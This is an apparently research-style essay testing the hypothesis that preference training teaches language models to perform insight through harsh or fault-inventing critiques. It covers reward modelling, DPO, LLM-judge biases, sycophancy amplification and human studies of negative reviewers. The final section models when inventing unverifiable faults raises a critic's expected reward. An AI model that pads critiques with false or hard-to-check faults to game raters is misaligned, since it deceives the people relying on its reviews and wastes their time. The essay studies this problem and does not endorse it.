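# Does preference training teach language models to use harshness as a show of insight?

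## The claim, and how preference training works

Language models are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. People now use them to review code, grade essays and referee scientific papers. Each of these jobs involves writing a critique, a text that describes the faults or merits of a piece of work, or both. Developers shape how models write partly through preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people, or other models, chose over alternatives. One hypothesis is that this training makes models too harsh. If the people choosing between answers assume that a harsh critic is a clever one, they will choose harsh critiques more often, and training will then reward the model for reporting faults whether or not they exist.

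The word "harsh" has several meanings in ordinary speech, and we can't test the hypothesis until we separate them. A small piece of code is enough to do that.

### Four reviews of one function

This Java function looks for a number in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range in which the number could be.

```java
static int find(int[] a, int key) {
    int low = 0;
    int high = a.length - 1;
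    while (low <= high) {
        int mid = (low + high) / 2;
        if (a[mid] < key) low = mid + 1;
        else if (a[mid] > key) high = mid - 1;
        else return mid;
    }
    return -1;
}
```

The binary search has one bug. Microsoft's *Does your binary search work?* (2006) says the search breaks when the sum of the low and high values exceeds the largest supported integer, which is 2,147,483,647 in Java. A larger sum wraps round to a negative number, which makes `mid` negative and crashes the program. The bug is easy to miss because only an array of more than about a billion entries can trigger it. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) described his shock at learning that a binary search was broken even though the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved it correct and tested it.

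Suppose four reviewers read the function and each reports one fault.

| | Mild wording | Harsh wording |
|---|---|---|
| The fault is real | "On a very long array `low + high` can overflow and `mid` goes negative. `low + (high - low) / 2` avoids it." | "`low + high` overflows on a long array. Anyone competent knows this. Amateur work." |
| The fault is not there | "I think the loop stops before it checks the last remaining entry. Could you look at the condition?" | "The loop never checks the last remaining entry. Did the author even run this?" |

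The complaint about the loop is false, because the condition is `low <= high`, so the loop runs once more when the two are equal.

Harshness is wording more negative or contemptuous than the stated faults require. It changes from left to right in the table, while the reported fault stays the same. A false fault is one that the critique reports but the work does not have. Whether the reported fault is false changes from top to bottom, while the tone stays roughly the same. Fault-finding is the number and claimed seriousness of the faults a critique lists, true or false. Each of the four reviewers lists one fault. If the courteous reviewer who spotted the overflow adds that `a` is a poor name for an array, fault-finding goes up, but the review is still neither harsh nor wrong. The added comment becomes a nitpick if the reviewer presents this true but trivial fault as if it mattered.

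Severity is a rater's steady tendency to score lower than a reference rater on the same work, so detecting it takes more than one review. If the courteous reviewer gives this function 4 out of 10 where the reference rater gives 7, and stays about three points below on the next fifty functions, that reviewer is severe, even without ever writing a rude word. The false rejection rate is the share of correct work that a critic declares faulty. Because this function is faulty, measuring that rate requires corrected versions.

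*The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds two further measures of a critique's quality, after splitting it into the smallest claims that make sense alone. Precision is the share of those claims that are factual. Recall is the share of the points in a reference critique that the critique covers. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If each fault counts as one claim, a review that names only the overflow scores 1 on all three measures. A review that also names the imaginary loop error has precision 0.5, recall 1 and F1 0.67. Adding eight more invented faults lowers precision to 0.1 and F1 to 0.18 but leaves recall at 1, so a critic whose only goal was recall would have no reason to stop listing faults.

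Tone does not affect any of these measures, and neither do nitpicks, which are factual. The choice of reference does. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) prints a scoring prompt that counts how many of the model's points match human critiques. Precision is that count divided by the number of points the model generated, and recall is the count divided by the number of points in the reference. A real fault that the human reviewers overlooked therefore counts against the critic. If Bentley's readers had supplied the reference in 1999, the true and mild review above would have scored zero. The prompt also assigns a precision of zero to a critique with no points in it. This is harmless when the task is to compare two answers, as it was in that paper, but it would penalise a code reviewer for raising no issues with sound code.

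### From choices to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They have it write several answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the one they prefer or ranks them all. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose method became the standard, this stage used about 33,000 prompts with four to nine answers each, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Developers usually keep only which answer in a pair the rater preferred, not by how much, so a slight preference for a harsh review over a mild one is recorded the same way as a strong preference.

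The choices then train a reward model, a model that gives any answer a score. It is normally a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of the text into one number, *r*. The Bradley–Terry formula connects scores to choices:

```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(rA - rB))
```

Two of the reviews report the real overflow, one mildly and one harshly. If 69 raters in 100 choose the harsh one, the formula matches that share when the harsh review scores 0.8 more than the mild one. Only the difference matters, so scores of 1.2 and 0.4 give the same probability as 101.2 and 100.4. Training reaches such scores by reducing a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to each rater's actual choice. At a gap of 0.8, the loss is 0.37 when a rater picks the harsh review and 1.17 when a rater picks the mild one, so each choice of the mild review shifts the scores more than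 each choice of the harsh one.

The score applies to the whole text and doesn't separate the effect of tone from the effect of accuracy. Training could therefore favor harshness even when raters care only about accuracy. If the harsh reviews in the training pairs were more often the accurate ones, these raters would choose them more often, and the reward model could learn to give harsh text higher scores.

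In the last step an algorithm adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher. Left alone it would drift into text that pleases the reward model and nobody else, so developers subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and a weight β sets its price. Lambert derives the exact optimum:

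```
new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(r/β) / Z
```

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model writes the harsh review 20% of the time and the mild one 80%, and the gap in score is 0.8 as before. With β at 1, the harsh share rises to 36%. With β at 0.25, a weaker penalty, it rises to 86%, which is more often than the raters chose the harsh review (69%).

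A reward model can also select answers without changing the model that writes them. In best-of-N sampling, the model drafts N answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If harsh drafts always score higher, by any margin, the user sees a harsh answer whenever at least one draft is harsh. With the same 20% starting rate, that happens 59% of the time when N is 4 and 97% of the time when N is 16.

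Lambert calls the general danger over-optimisation. The reward model's score keeps rising during training while real quality first improves and then declines, because the score is only a proxy for quality. Lambert's examples include wordy, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. Under the hypothesis, contempt and invented bugs also raise the score without making answers more helpful.

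The choices can also come from an LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to score answers or to pick the better of two. Its picks can train a reward model or replace it. The main attraction is price. Lambert puts a single human preference at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and a model's at under a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human choices are noisy with little bias, while a model's are consistent and biased. If a thousand raters have mixed tastes in tone, their preferences partly cancel out, but a single judge that slightly favours severity repeats that bias across all its choices.

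*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng et al., 2026) lists the biases already documented in such judges. Their verdicts can shift with the order, length or formatting of the answers, and the scores a judge gives two answers separately can contradict its verdict when it compares them side by side. Prompt writers try to prevent some of these biases. Lambert reprints the instructions for MT-Bench, a chat evaluation, which tell the judge to consider depth, among other qualities, and to disregard the order and length of the answers, but do not mention tone.

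Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. The quantity β × log(new probability / old probability) replaces the reward model's score. In the ideal case the result is the same, so 69 choices in 100 and a β of 0.25 again turn 20% into 86%. In practice, Lambert notes, DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, the rejected one by more, and may raise the probability of text that was in neither. Most popular datasets for DPO and related methods now contain choices made by a model, so the question becomes whether the model judges, rather than people, favour harshness.

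Preference training is also only one of several training stages. Developers in 2026 combine it with imitation of example answers, with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, and often with a stage that merges several specialist models into one. A model that criticizes harshly may have learned to do so in any of these stages.

### What "performing insight through harshness" means

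A language model performs insight through harshness when its criticism is more negative than the work warrants, and the cause is that training rewarded negativity as a sign of insight. The word "performs" doesn't imply intention. Most of the confusion comes from finding excess negativity and assuming that training caused it in this way. Criticism can be too negative through contemptuous wording, invented or exaggerated faults, or marks that are too low, so a polite review that lists six imaginary bugs counts as too negative.

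A rater can be strict without being harsher than the work's faults justify. Such a rater may score everything three points lower than a colleague does, but checking confirms the faults they identify, and they still score better work higher. Adding three points to each of their scores removes the disagreement. The same correction would not help with a critic that rates both good and bad work as bad.

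Excessive fault-finding sometimes comes from plain error instead. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer built at OpenAI. With a default prompt and only the changed lines to read, the GPT-5 model found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole repository and run the code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. The false alarms therefore came at least partly from missing information, since a tendency to find fault would not obviously weaken because the model could see more files.

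Caution under uncertainty can look much like fault-finding for show. Trębacz and colleagues write the value of reporting a suspected bug as

```
P(correct) × cost saved - cost of checking - P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

To take invented numbers, suppose a caught bug saves 60 minutes, a check takes 5 and a false alarm wastes another 10. A report is then worth making if its chance of being right is above 21%. If the bug would cost 600 minutes, the threshold falls to about 2.5%, and a sensible reviewer will be wrong most of the time. A critic that reports doubtful bugs out of caution should report fewer as the stakes fall, and should admit its doubts, as the mild reviewer does in asking the author to look at the loop condition. By the same formula, a nitpick that is certainly true but saves one minute and takes five to check has a net value of minus four minutes.

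A model may also be harsh because the prompt asked it to be. The same OpenAI team could steer its reviewer with instructions that ranged from "only output the most critical and certain breaking issues" to a request for as many findings as possible, and precision and recall changed accordingly. A brutal review written on request is therefore little evidence about preference training, so any test needs at least a neutrally worded prompt.

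Training can also make a critic too harsh when the reward doesn't depend on whether readers admire harshness. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes training a critic on grade-school mathematics, with a reward based on how another model answered after reading its critiques. One version of the reward made the critic too conservative, so that it encouraged the other model to leave its answers alone. Another made it aggressive, which helped to correct wrong answers but increased the risk of spoiling right ones. Training made the aggressive critic more negative than the work warranted, but the definition excludes this case because the reward was for repaired answers, not for a reader's opinion of the critic. From the outside, though, this critic could behave identically to one that fits the definition.

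Some cases are hard to classify under the definition. Suppose a reviewer in 1999 had sneered that Bentley's program was obviously broken, with no idea why. The reviewer would have been right by luck, so on that review alone, the verdict was warranted and only the sneer was excessive. But the definition concerns a disposition, which can be tested by giving the same reviewer the corrected program. If the reviewer had seen the overflow, they would now approve. Another sneer would show that they were never responding to the code. A single review can't settle whether a critic performs insight, however rude or mistaken it is, but reviews of paired works that differ only in the fault can provide strong evidence.

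People can disagree even about what is "warranted". One anonymous reader replied under Microsoft's post that their own binary search worked, in the sense that they had documented the size limit. For a team whose arrays hold a few thousand entries, objecting to the overflow is arguably a nitpick. A study's reference for measuring excess has to include what the work is for, because otherwise the critic and the author may both be right.

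A model may also be contemptuous because it imitates contemptuous reviews in its pretraining text. This would look the same as contempt learned from preference training, and only a comparison with the same model before preference training can distinguish the two causes.

### The hypothesis as five premises

The full claim is a chain:

1. Readers over-credit harsh critics, taking them for more insightful than they are.
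2. The people who supply preferences share this habit and cannot cheaply check what a critique claims.
3. Reward models and LLM judges reproduce the habit.
4. Optimisation amplifies it.
5. Deployed critics show it.

A chain of premises like this is weaker than it sounds. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole chain about a one in three chance. A later premise can also be true even if an earlier one is false, so refuting an early premise does not by itself show that models don't use harshness to seem insightful.

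If readers take harshness as a sign of insight, they should rate a harsh critic as more intelligent than a mild one who reports the same faults in the same work. Equal or higher ratings for the mild critic would count against this premise. A preference for harsh critics would be justified if they were more accurate and readers gave them only as much extra credit as their accuracy warranted.

Raters in preference training are mostly third parties, who compare critiques of work that is not their own. The person whose work is criticized has other motives, which pull towards sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Checking a critique is difficult partly because the pay allows little time. At a dollar a choice, a programmer who earns $60 an hour has one minute to decide whether `low + high` can overflow. In the human evaluation in *Training Language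 Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), people preferred the critiques from one baseline method to those from two others, yet revisions based on all three were of comparable quality. This suggests that the critiques raters prefer are not always more useful. By contrast, Sun and colleagues found that critiques with better precision and recall did lead to better revisions. These findings are consistent with raters responding to something besides substance, but they don't identify it as harshness. The premise would fail if raters reliably rejected critiques with planted false faults, or if a quick check, such as running the code, were a normal part of their job. According to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI's raters for its critic model CriticGPT did have to mark invented bugs and nitpicks.

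The cleanest way to test reward models and judges is to change one surface feature of an answer and hold the rest fixed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used such matched pairs to compare the choices of preference models with those of people. On average, the bias features correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's preferences. So a trained model can favour a feature that people, if anything, slightly dislike. If harshness behaved the same way, the third premise would be true and the second false, and surveys of human raters would not reveal the problem. If the harsh answer in each matched pair scored the same as the other or lower, that would count against the third premise.

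Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the mathematics for the fourth. They prove that optimisation increases a behaviour exactly when, among the starting model's own answers, the behaviour has a positive covariance with e^(r/β), the exponential weight from the formula above. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the increase equals the starting share of answers with it, times the share without it, times the difference in average weight between the two groups, divided by Z. The increase is therefore zero if the starting model never shows the behaviour. In the running example, the share of harsh reviews rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 23.5 / 5.7, or 0.66, from 20% to 86%.

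Their analysis also shows why counting how often harshness wins is not enough. When the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters, the average log-odds of a win determine the average gap in reward. Suppose there are ten equally common harsh reviews, each compared with the same mild one. Nine of them win 60% of the time, and the tenth, which is blatantly false, wins 1% of the time. Harsh reviews win 54% of comparisons, yet their average log-odds are about −0.09, so very light optimisation slightly reduces harshness. With β at 1, however, the harsh share rises from 20% to about 25%, because training discards the one review that raters detested and keeps the nine they mildly liked. If this happens in practice, punishing obvious falsehoods will not remove harshness and may only select for the kind that raters fail to catch.

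Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on agreement with a user's false belief. They sorted prompts by whether public reward models gave agreeing or correcting answers the higher average score, then applied best-of-N sampling. As N increased, agreement became more common on prompts where it scored higher and less common on the rest. The same experiment could easily be run with harsh and mild reviews in place of agreement and correction. If the reward models scored harsh reviews higher but harshness did not increase with N, that would be evidence against the fourth premise. If they scored both kinds equally, the premise might still be true, but there would be no preference for harshness to amplify.

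The premise that deployed critics show this habit is the easiest to check, but it is also easy to read too much into the results. Low false rejection rates on correct work would count against it, as would marks at or above those of competent human graders. High false rejection rates and low marks would show only that the critics are too harsh, not that preference training made them so. To show that, the critic would have to be harsher than the same model before preference training, under a neutral prompt and with the same information. Some developers also train against excessive harshness. Trębacz and colleagues accepted over-sensitive checks as a training signal for models that write code, but they accepted lower recall in the reviewer they shipped, reasoning that programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms.

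## Whether readers take harsh critics to be more intelligent

The best-known evidence that readers mistake negativity for intelligence comes from the psychologist Teresa Amabile's *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), which reported two experiments in which participants judged the writers of book reviews. The reviews came from the *New York Times*, according to Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023). Some texts were excerpts from real negative and positive reviews. Others were versions Amabile had edited so that "the balance of the reviews varied but the content did not", according to the abstract, reprinted in the blog post *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*. The real excerpts read naturally, but critics who disliked a book may have written sharper reviews, a possibility that the edited versions remove.

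Participants rated negative reviewers as significantly less likeable than positive reviewers, but more intelligent, competent and expert. They did so even when independent judges had found the positive review better in content and more forceful, so the ratings did not just reflect the content or force of the reviews.

Amabile varied whether a review's verdict was positive or negative, which is not quite the same as varying its harshness. If she had edited a review of the binary search in the same way, both versions would describe the loop and the overflow, but one would conclude that the code is good and the other that it is poor. Neither would sneer or invent a fault. Her experiments therefore support the claim that readers take negative reviewers to be more intelligent, but they don't show whether contempt would strengthen that effect or eliminate it.

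The drop in likeability is a bigger problem for the hypothesis than it was for Amabile. She could record intelligence and likeability separately, but a rater in preference training makes one choice. If harshness makes a reviewer seem more intelligent but less likeable, that choice depends on which quality the rater cares about more. This loss of likeability is well established. *Interpersonal chemistry through negativity* describes experiments from 1977 in which Folkes and Sears had people evaluate politicians, films, cities and college courses. Those who seemed to like almost everything came across as more likeable than those who didn't. Likeability may matter more to someone choosing a chat assistant than to someone choosing a code reviewer.

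### Whether harsh critics deserve the extra credit

Readers may be partly right to think harsh critics more intelligent. Gallo and colleagues (2016) studied 1,044 reviewers of funding applications and found that those who considered themselves more expert tended to be harsher. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) cites that result but reports only a marginal difference in its own test for the same pattern, which used a sample about a sixth of the size. Self-assessed expertise is also a weak measure, because a reviewer can be confident and severe without knowing more than other reviewers.

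A weak link between negativity and expertise would justify only a little extra credit. Suppose that half of all critics are experts, and that experts write negative reviews 60% of the time and novices 50%. A reader who knows only that a review is negative should then put the chance that an expert wrote it at 0.30 / 0.55, or about 55%. A reader who moved from 50% to 75% would be giving the critic too much credit. Amabile's ratings have no such benchmark. But her participants could read the reviews, and they still favoured the negative reviewer when the positive review was better, which suggests that they gave the verdict too much weight.

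Pessimistic judges can also be less accurate. In a 2016 study of the circus industry that Progress Focused summarises, Justin Berg asked professionals to predict how audiences would like new acts, then showed the acts to a large audience. Managers, whose job includes choosing the acts, did no better than laypeople. Creators predicted the success of other creators' acts more accurately, and their advantage was greatest for the most novel acts. Managers undervalued those acts, so anyone who took their doubts as a sign of expertise would have been misled.

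### Negative consumer reviewers lose credibility

Kim and Goodman (2023), in *Are Critics More Credible?*, found the opposite of what Amabile's result would predict. In the first of their twelve studies, 347 undergraduates read either a one-star or a five-star review of a blender. The reviews used the same vocabulary and covered the same topic. The students rated how credible, expert, unbiased, trustworthy and honest the reviewer seemed. The negative reviewer averaged 3.60 and the positive one 4.31.

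The researchers then tested whether they could remove the penalty. They gave some reviewers of a hiking trail a "Verified Park Ranger" badge, which raised credibility from 4.34 to 5.06 but did not remove the penalty for negative reviewers. A buyer who complains about a wine might just seem bad at choosing wine, so they had some reviewers win the bottle instead. The penalty remained, as it did when participants had just read an article about fake reviews and when their goal was to find products to avoid. One further study, of reviews of a scale, found no significant difference. Including that study, the pooled effect was −0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to −0.27. If ratings follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen rating of a negative reviewer would be higher than one of a positive reviewer about 39% of the time.

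Kim and Goodman's explanation is that people expect reviews to be positive and think less of a reviewer who breaks that norm. On Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, 68% of reviews give four or five stars. To test the explanation, Kim and Goodman chose review subjects that readers would not expect to be praised.

| Subject of the review | Credibility of negative reviewer | Credibility of positive reviewer |
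|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner, no information about the brand | 3.60 | 4.41 |
| Vacuum cleaner from an unknown new brand | 4.22 | 4.07 |
| Batteries and chocolates | 3.94 | 4.61 |
| Public car parks and driver's licence offices | 4.21 | 4.24 |

The penalty for critics disappears in the second and fourth rows, but they gain no clear advantage. The 0.15 lead for critics of the new brand could easily be due to chance. A norm of positivity can therefore explain why critics of blenders lose credibility, but the lack of such a norm is not enough to explain why Amabile's critics gained it.

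The two sets of studies used different questions, which could explain part of the conflict. Credibility includes honesty, so a critic could seem more intelligent but less honest and get a lower average score. This is probably not the full explanation, because in two studies covering six products, Kim and Goodman used only three items, two of them about expertise and knowledge, and negative reviewers still scored 0.37 points lower each time.

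The subject of the review probably matters more. An earlier abstract of Amabile's work, from 1981, quoted in Three-Toed Sloth's *New Year's Eve Self-Knowledge Blogging* (2007), restricts the hypothesis to people who evaluate "intellectual products". Finding fault with a novel takes some skill at reading, whereas anyone can notice that a blender leaks. Kim and Goodman's data fit this pattern. In their two studies, the penalty was 0.27 and 0.12 points for wine, films and chocolate, compared with 0.47 and 0.61 for scales, thermometers and vacuum cleaners. But the critic never scored higher, even for products people buy for pleasure.

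Kim and Goodman's work is stronger evidence than Amabile's about human readers in general. More than 4,800 people took part, and the researchers registered several of the studies in advance and reported the one that failed. But the critiques that matter here are of code, essays and scientific papers, which are intellectual products, so Amabile's older and smaller body of evidence may be the better guide. Kim and Goodman leave academic criticism to future research.

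### Critics who want to look clever

Some critics act as if they expect harshness to impress people. In two experiments published in 1982, Amabile and Ann Glazebrook found that people became more negative when they felt insecure about their intellectual standing or expected a higher-status audience. Bryan Gibson and E. Oberlander took up the idea in *Wanting to Appear Smart* (2008), which treats excessive criticism as an indirect way to manage one's image.

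*Trying to create an impression can alter your perception of others* (Jarrett, 2010) describes five experiments by Gibson and Elizabeth Poposki with hundreds of undergraduates. Each participant watched a short film and then discussed it over a webcam with a supposed fellow student, who was working for the researchers. The researchers told half of the participants to make a particular impression. Those who tried to display a trait saw less of it in the other person, so someone trying to appear smart would think their partner less smart. If the same thing happens when people judge written work, a reviewer who wants to seem clever may sincerely come to think the work is worse than it is.

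Wanting to seem intelligent by being negative doesn't mean it works. Amabile and Glazebrook did not test whether their more negative raters seemed any smarter, which is why Amabile needed the later experiments. In a column published by the Association for Psychological Science, an editor with experience at four journals argued that savage reviewers make themselves look bad. This is one person's opinion, but it concerns contemptuous reviews, which neither Amabile nor Kim and Goodman studied separately. Reviewers might gain respect for a negative verdict but lose it if they are openly savage.

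Even if harshness doesn't impress readers, critics' motives could affect language models, because people trying to look clever may have written some of the harsh reviews in pretraining text.

### Peer review

Scholarly reviewing is closer to the critiques that models write, since reviewers assess intellectual work and are expected to find fault. It also provides evidence on three claims that are easy to confuse: that some reviewers are severe, that negative reviews have more influence, and that people think negative reviews are better. Only the third bears directly on whether readers give harsh critics too much credit.

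Some reviewers are consistently harsher than others, but this explains only a small part of the variation in scores. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) analysed scores from the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They treated each score as the sum of the paper's quality, the reviewer's general leniency or severity, and a remainder specific to that reviewer's reading of that paper. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) reports their estimates, which imply that quality accounts for about 45% of the variance in scores, severity for 9% and the remainder for 46%. A reviewer one standard deviation more severe than average scored papers about half a point lower. A very low score is therefore more often due to a reviewer's dislike of that particular paper than to the reviewer's general severity.

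Negative scores do influence evaluators more than positive ones. In two field experiments at a research university, described in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) had 369 evaluators judge 97 projects competing for real grants, and varied whether the scores they saw from others were higher or lower than their own. The working paper, *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, reports that evaluators were more likely to lower their scores after seeing lower ones than to raise them after seeing higher ones. Whether the other evaluators were intellectually close to them or distant made no measurable difference.

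This need not mean that the evaluators admired the critics. If nine people approve the binary search and a tenth gives it a low score, the tenth may have noticed the overflow. A high score gives less reason to revise, because faults are easy to miss. Evaluators who revise downwards more readily than upwards could therefore be reasoning well, as long as low scores tend to come from faults that others missed. If low scores come from severity instead, one severe rater can pull down everyone else's scores.

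Agreement among reviewers is even weaker evidence. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that reviewers' scores at ICLR, another machine learning conference, moved closer together after authors replied to the reviews. But scores can converge upwards as well as downwards, and the people who oversee the reviewers often ask them to reach a consensus. The analysis had no control group of reviewers who never saw the other reviews, so it could not attribute the convergence to the reviewers' influence on one another.

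A critic can also influence readers without earning their respect. Colorado State University's *Why negative reviews could have more of an impact* describes research by Hamed Qahri-Saremi, who says negative information about an online service changes people's attitudes more strongly than the positive information they expect. Yet Kim and Goodman found that people thought less of negative reviewers. The same review can have both effects if a reader doubts the reviewer but still decides not to risk buying the product.

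### Whether people rate negative reviews as better

At NeurIPS in 2022, Goldberg and colleagues recruited 7,740 volunteers to rate the quality of 9,870 reviews on a seven-point scale. The volunteers had access to the papers under review. Some were authors rating reviews of their own papers. The rest were other reviewers of the same paper, meta-reviewers (who oversee the reviewing of many papers), and outside experts who had not handled the paper.

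The researchers saw no strong trend between how negative a review's score was and how good third parties thought the review was, but authors showed a clear tendency to rate positive reviews higher. To check that the positive reviews weren't simply better, the researchers matched 418 pairs of reviews that the same author had received on the same paper. The reviews in each pair had similar lengths and third-party ratings, but one recommended acceptance and the other rejection. Authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher. Preferences about critiques are therefore likely to be biased against harshness when they come from the people criticised.

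The flat result for third parties is the most relevant evidence against the premise, but it isn't decisive because it comes from a plot of real reviews, which differ in much besides their verdict. If negative reviews at NeurIPS were worse on average, perhaps because hurried reviewers reject papers by default, an undeserved bonus for negativity could cancel out the difference. The opposite could also happen. Amabile's edited excerpts avoid this problem, as would an experiment that edited the verdicts of NeurIPS reviews. A review's score also doesn't measure how harsh its wording is, since a reviewer can recommend rejection politely.

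Reviewers do seem to get credit for finding faults, at least when the faults are real. In a 1998 study that Goldberg and colleagues describe, researchers wrote a fictitious medical manuscript with known flaws, sent it out for review and had editors rate the reviews. The ratings correlated somewhat with the number of flaws the reviewer reported. It is sensible to credit reviewers for real flaws, but an editor who had not planted the flaws might give the same credit for imaginary ones, which the study did not test.

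Goldberg and colleagues did show that experts give reviews credit for material that adds nothing. They padded ten reviews, for instance by repeating the summary in other sections and copying in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding any new assessment of the paper. They randomly assigned 458 outside experts to rate either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. In comparisons between one rating of each version of the same review, the padded version scored higher 64% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Meta-reviewers also favoured the padded versions, by 0.39 points compared with 0.58 for ordinary reviewers.

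The bias was largest on coverage, the extent to which a review deals with everything it should. Padding raised that rating by 0.83 on a five-point scale, although it added nothing new. A list of invented or trivial faults can also make a review look thorough, and it is harder to recognise as padding than a copied abstract. Such lists would probably raise ratings by a similar amount, but this is a guess, because Goldberg and colleagues added no criticism to their reviews.

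Length may not help every negative critic. Kellogg Insight, quoting the researchers Shani and Bassamboo, reports that a longer positive online review can make its writer seem more credible, but a long negative one "might seem like a rant", particularly if the user is very inexperienced or very experienced. Readers of online reviews may take a long complaint as a sign of anger, while readers of a referee's report expect a long list of problems.

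The NeurIPS results also complicate Lambert's rule of thumb that human choices are noisy with little bias. The choices were noisy, since two people who rated the same two reviews disagreed about which was better 28% to 32% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% by chance. But the experts also shared a bias toward padding, and collecting more ratings would measure that bias more precisely without removing it.

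*The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025), a position paper, proposes a remedy for both biases. Conferences would release reviews to authors in two stages, so that authors could give feedback without retaliating for a bad score, and would limit the length of what authors see first. Developers could adapt the idea by asking raters to judge the faults a critique points out before showing them its verdict.

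### How these readers compare with preference raters

The less able preference raters are to judge the work, the more they will probably behave like Amabile's participants rather than the NeurIPS experts. Amabile's participants read excerpts from reviews and had little else to go on, while the experts had the paper and knew the field. A rater who has a minute to compare two reviews of unfamiliar code can see the code, but may be no better able to check the reviews than a *New York Times* reader is to check a review of a novel they haven't read. Raters are most likely to give extra credit for negative verdicts in cases like this.

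Consumer reviews are a poor model for how people judge criticism that someone requested. Someone who has just read a request to find the problems in some code expects the answer to point out problems, so the penalty Kim and Goodman describe for breaking a norm of positivity should mostly disappear. The penalty could still apply when the request is open-ended, such as "What do you think of this essay?", because many people would expect some praise in the answer.

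Preference raters also see two critiques side by side, whereas each expert in the padding experiment saw one version. Direct comparison would make copied text obvious, and might reduce or reverse the preference for padding. Its effect on how raters judge harshness is harder to predict, because a polite reviewer could seem either more professional or less confident next to a sneering one.

The wording of the question also matters. Amabile asked about the reviewer's intelligence, and Goldberg and colleagues asked about the review's quality. Developers usually ask raters which answer is better or more helpful. A rater could think the harsh critic more intelligent, as Amabile's participants did, and still choose the mild critique because it is easier to act on.

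Even a slight preference for harsh reviews would matter after training. If raters chose the harsh review in 55% of comparisons, the gap in score would be 0.2 under the Bradley–Terry formula. With β at 0.25, optimisation would raise the share of harsh reviews from 20% to 36%. A preference that slight would not stand out in a plot of conference reviews.

Measuring this would require pairs of reviews that report the same real fault in different tones, like the two in the top row of the binary search table. A researcher would need about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 55% from an even split. The comparisons would cost about $780 at a dollar each, the lower end of Lambert's estimate for a human preference.

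## What raters reward when they compare critiques

Preference raters, unlike Amabile's participants, can look at the work being critiqued, so they should rate a critique lower if they notice that it claims a fault the work doesn't have. Whether training discourages such false claims depends on how often raters notice them and how much they lower the rating as a result.

### When an invented fault pays

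Suppose a critic has reviewed the binary search and could add one more claim, for instance that the loop stops too early. The claim is true with probability p. The rater gives credit g for a claim they believe, checks the claim with probability v, and deducts d if the check shows that it is false. Adding the claim raises the critique's expected rating when

```
p × g + (1 - p) × (1 - v) × g > (1 - p) × v × d
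```

Claims raise a critique's rating on average if the credit for true ones, and for false ones that the rater doesn't check, exceeds the expected deduction. If so, training will make such claims more common, even if the critic doesn't calculate any of this.

Let g be 1 and d be 2, so that a false claim costs twice as much when caught as a believed claim earns.

| How often the rater checks (v) | Average gain from a claim known to be false | A claim pays if its chance of being true is above |
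|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.4 | no minimum |
| 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.44 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.67 |

In general, making a claim raises the expected reward when p is greater than 1 − g / (v × (g + d)). If v is below g / (g + d), which is one third here, every claim raises the expected reward, however unlikely it is to be true.

The inequality multiplies the deduction by v, so telling raters to punish false faults more heavily has little effect if they rarely check. If they check one claim in twenty, the deduction must be more than 19 times the credit before making a claim known to be false lowers the expected score.

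When raters check everything, the inequality reduces to a rule for guessing in exams. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. A penalty of 2 makes t two thirds, as in the last row of the table. Most of the popular benchmarks the paper examines have no penalty for mistakes, so guessing is always at least as good as saying "I don't know". Similarly, if raters never check, a critic does at least as well by including a doubtful fault as by leaving it out, since leaving it out earns nothing.

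Trębacz and colleagues' formula penalizes every false alarm, but a rater penalizes only the ones they notice. The more false claims raters miss, the more often such a claim can raise a critique's rating while wasting the time of anyone who acts on it.

The inequality assumes that every claim earns the same credit, but a rater would probably give more for an alleged security hole than for a badly named variable, so inventing a serious fault would be rewarded more than inventing a minor one. It also assumes that every claim is equally likely to be checked. A rater can refute the complaint about the loop by running the function on an array with one entry, but checking a claim about an obscure compiler might take an afternoon, so training would tend to keep the false claims that take longest to refute.

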